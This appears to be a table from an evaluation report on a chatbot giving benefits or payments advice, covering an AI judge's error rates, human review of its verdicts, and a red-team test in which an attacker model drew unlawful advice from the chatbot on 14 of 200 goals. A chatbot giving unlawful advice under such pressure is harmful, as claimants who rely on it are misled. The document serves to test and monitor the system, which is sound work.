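| Validation sample | Two caseworkers labelled 1,000 random replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They found 40 bad replies. |
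| Error rates | The judge caught 32 of the 40 bad replies, a sensitivity of 80% (95% interval: 65% to 90%). It passed 912 of the 960 good ones, a specificity of 95% (93% to 96%). Only six bad replies were to people writing in a second language, too few for a separate figure. |
| Attack budget | An attacker model that saw only the chatbot's replies had 20 attempts at each of 200 goals. People confirmed unlawful advice on 14 goals. |
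| Human review | The judge graded 2,000 further replies and flagged 160. People read all 160 and confirmed 64 as bad. They also read 200 of the 1,840 passes and found two bad replies. |
| Changes since testing | Payment rates changed on 6 April, and nobody has retested questions about them. The supplier will withdraw the judge model in September. The firm has kept all the replies so that it can compare a new judge with the old one. |
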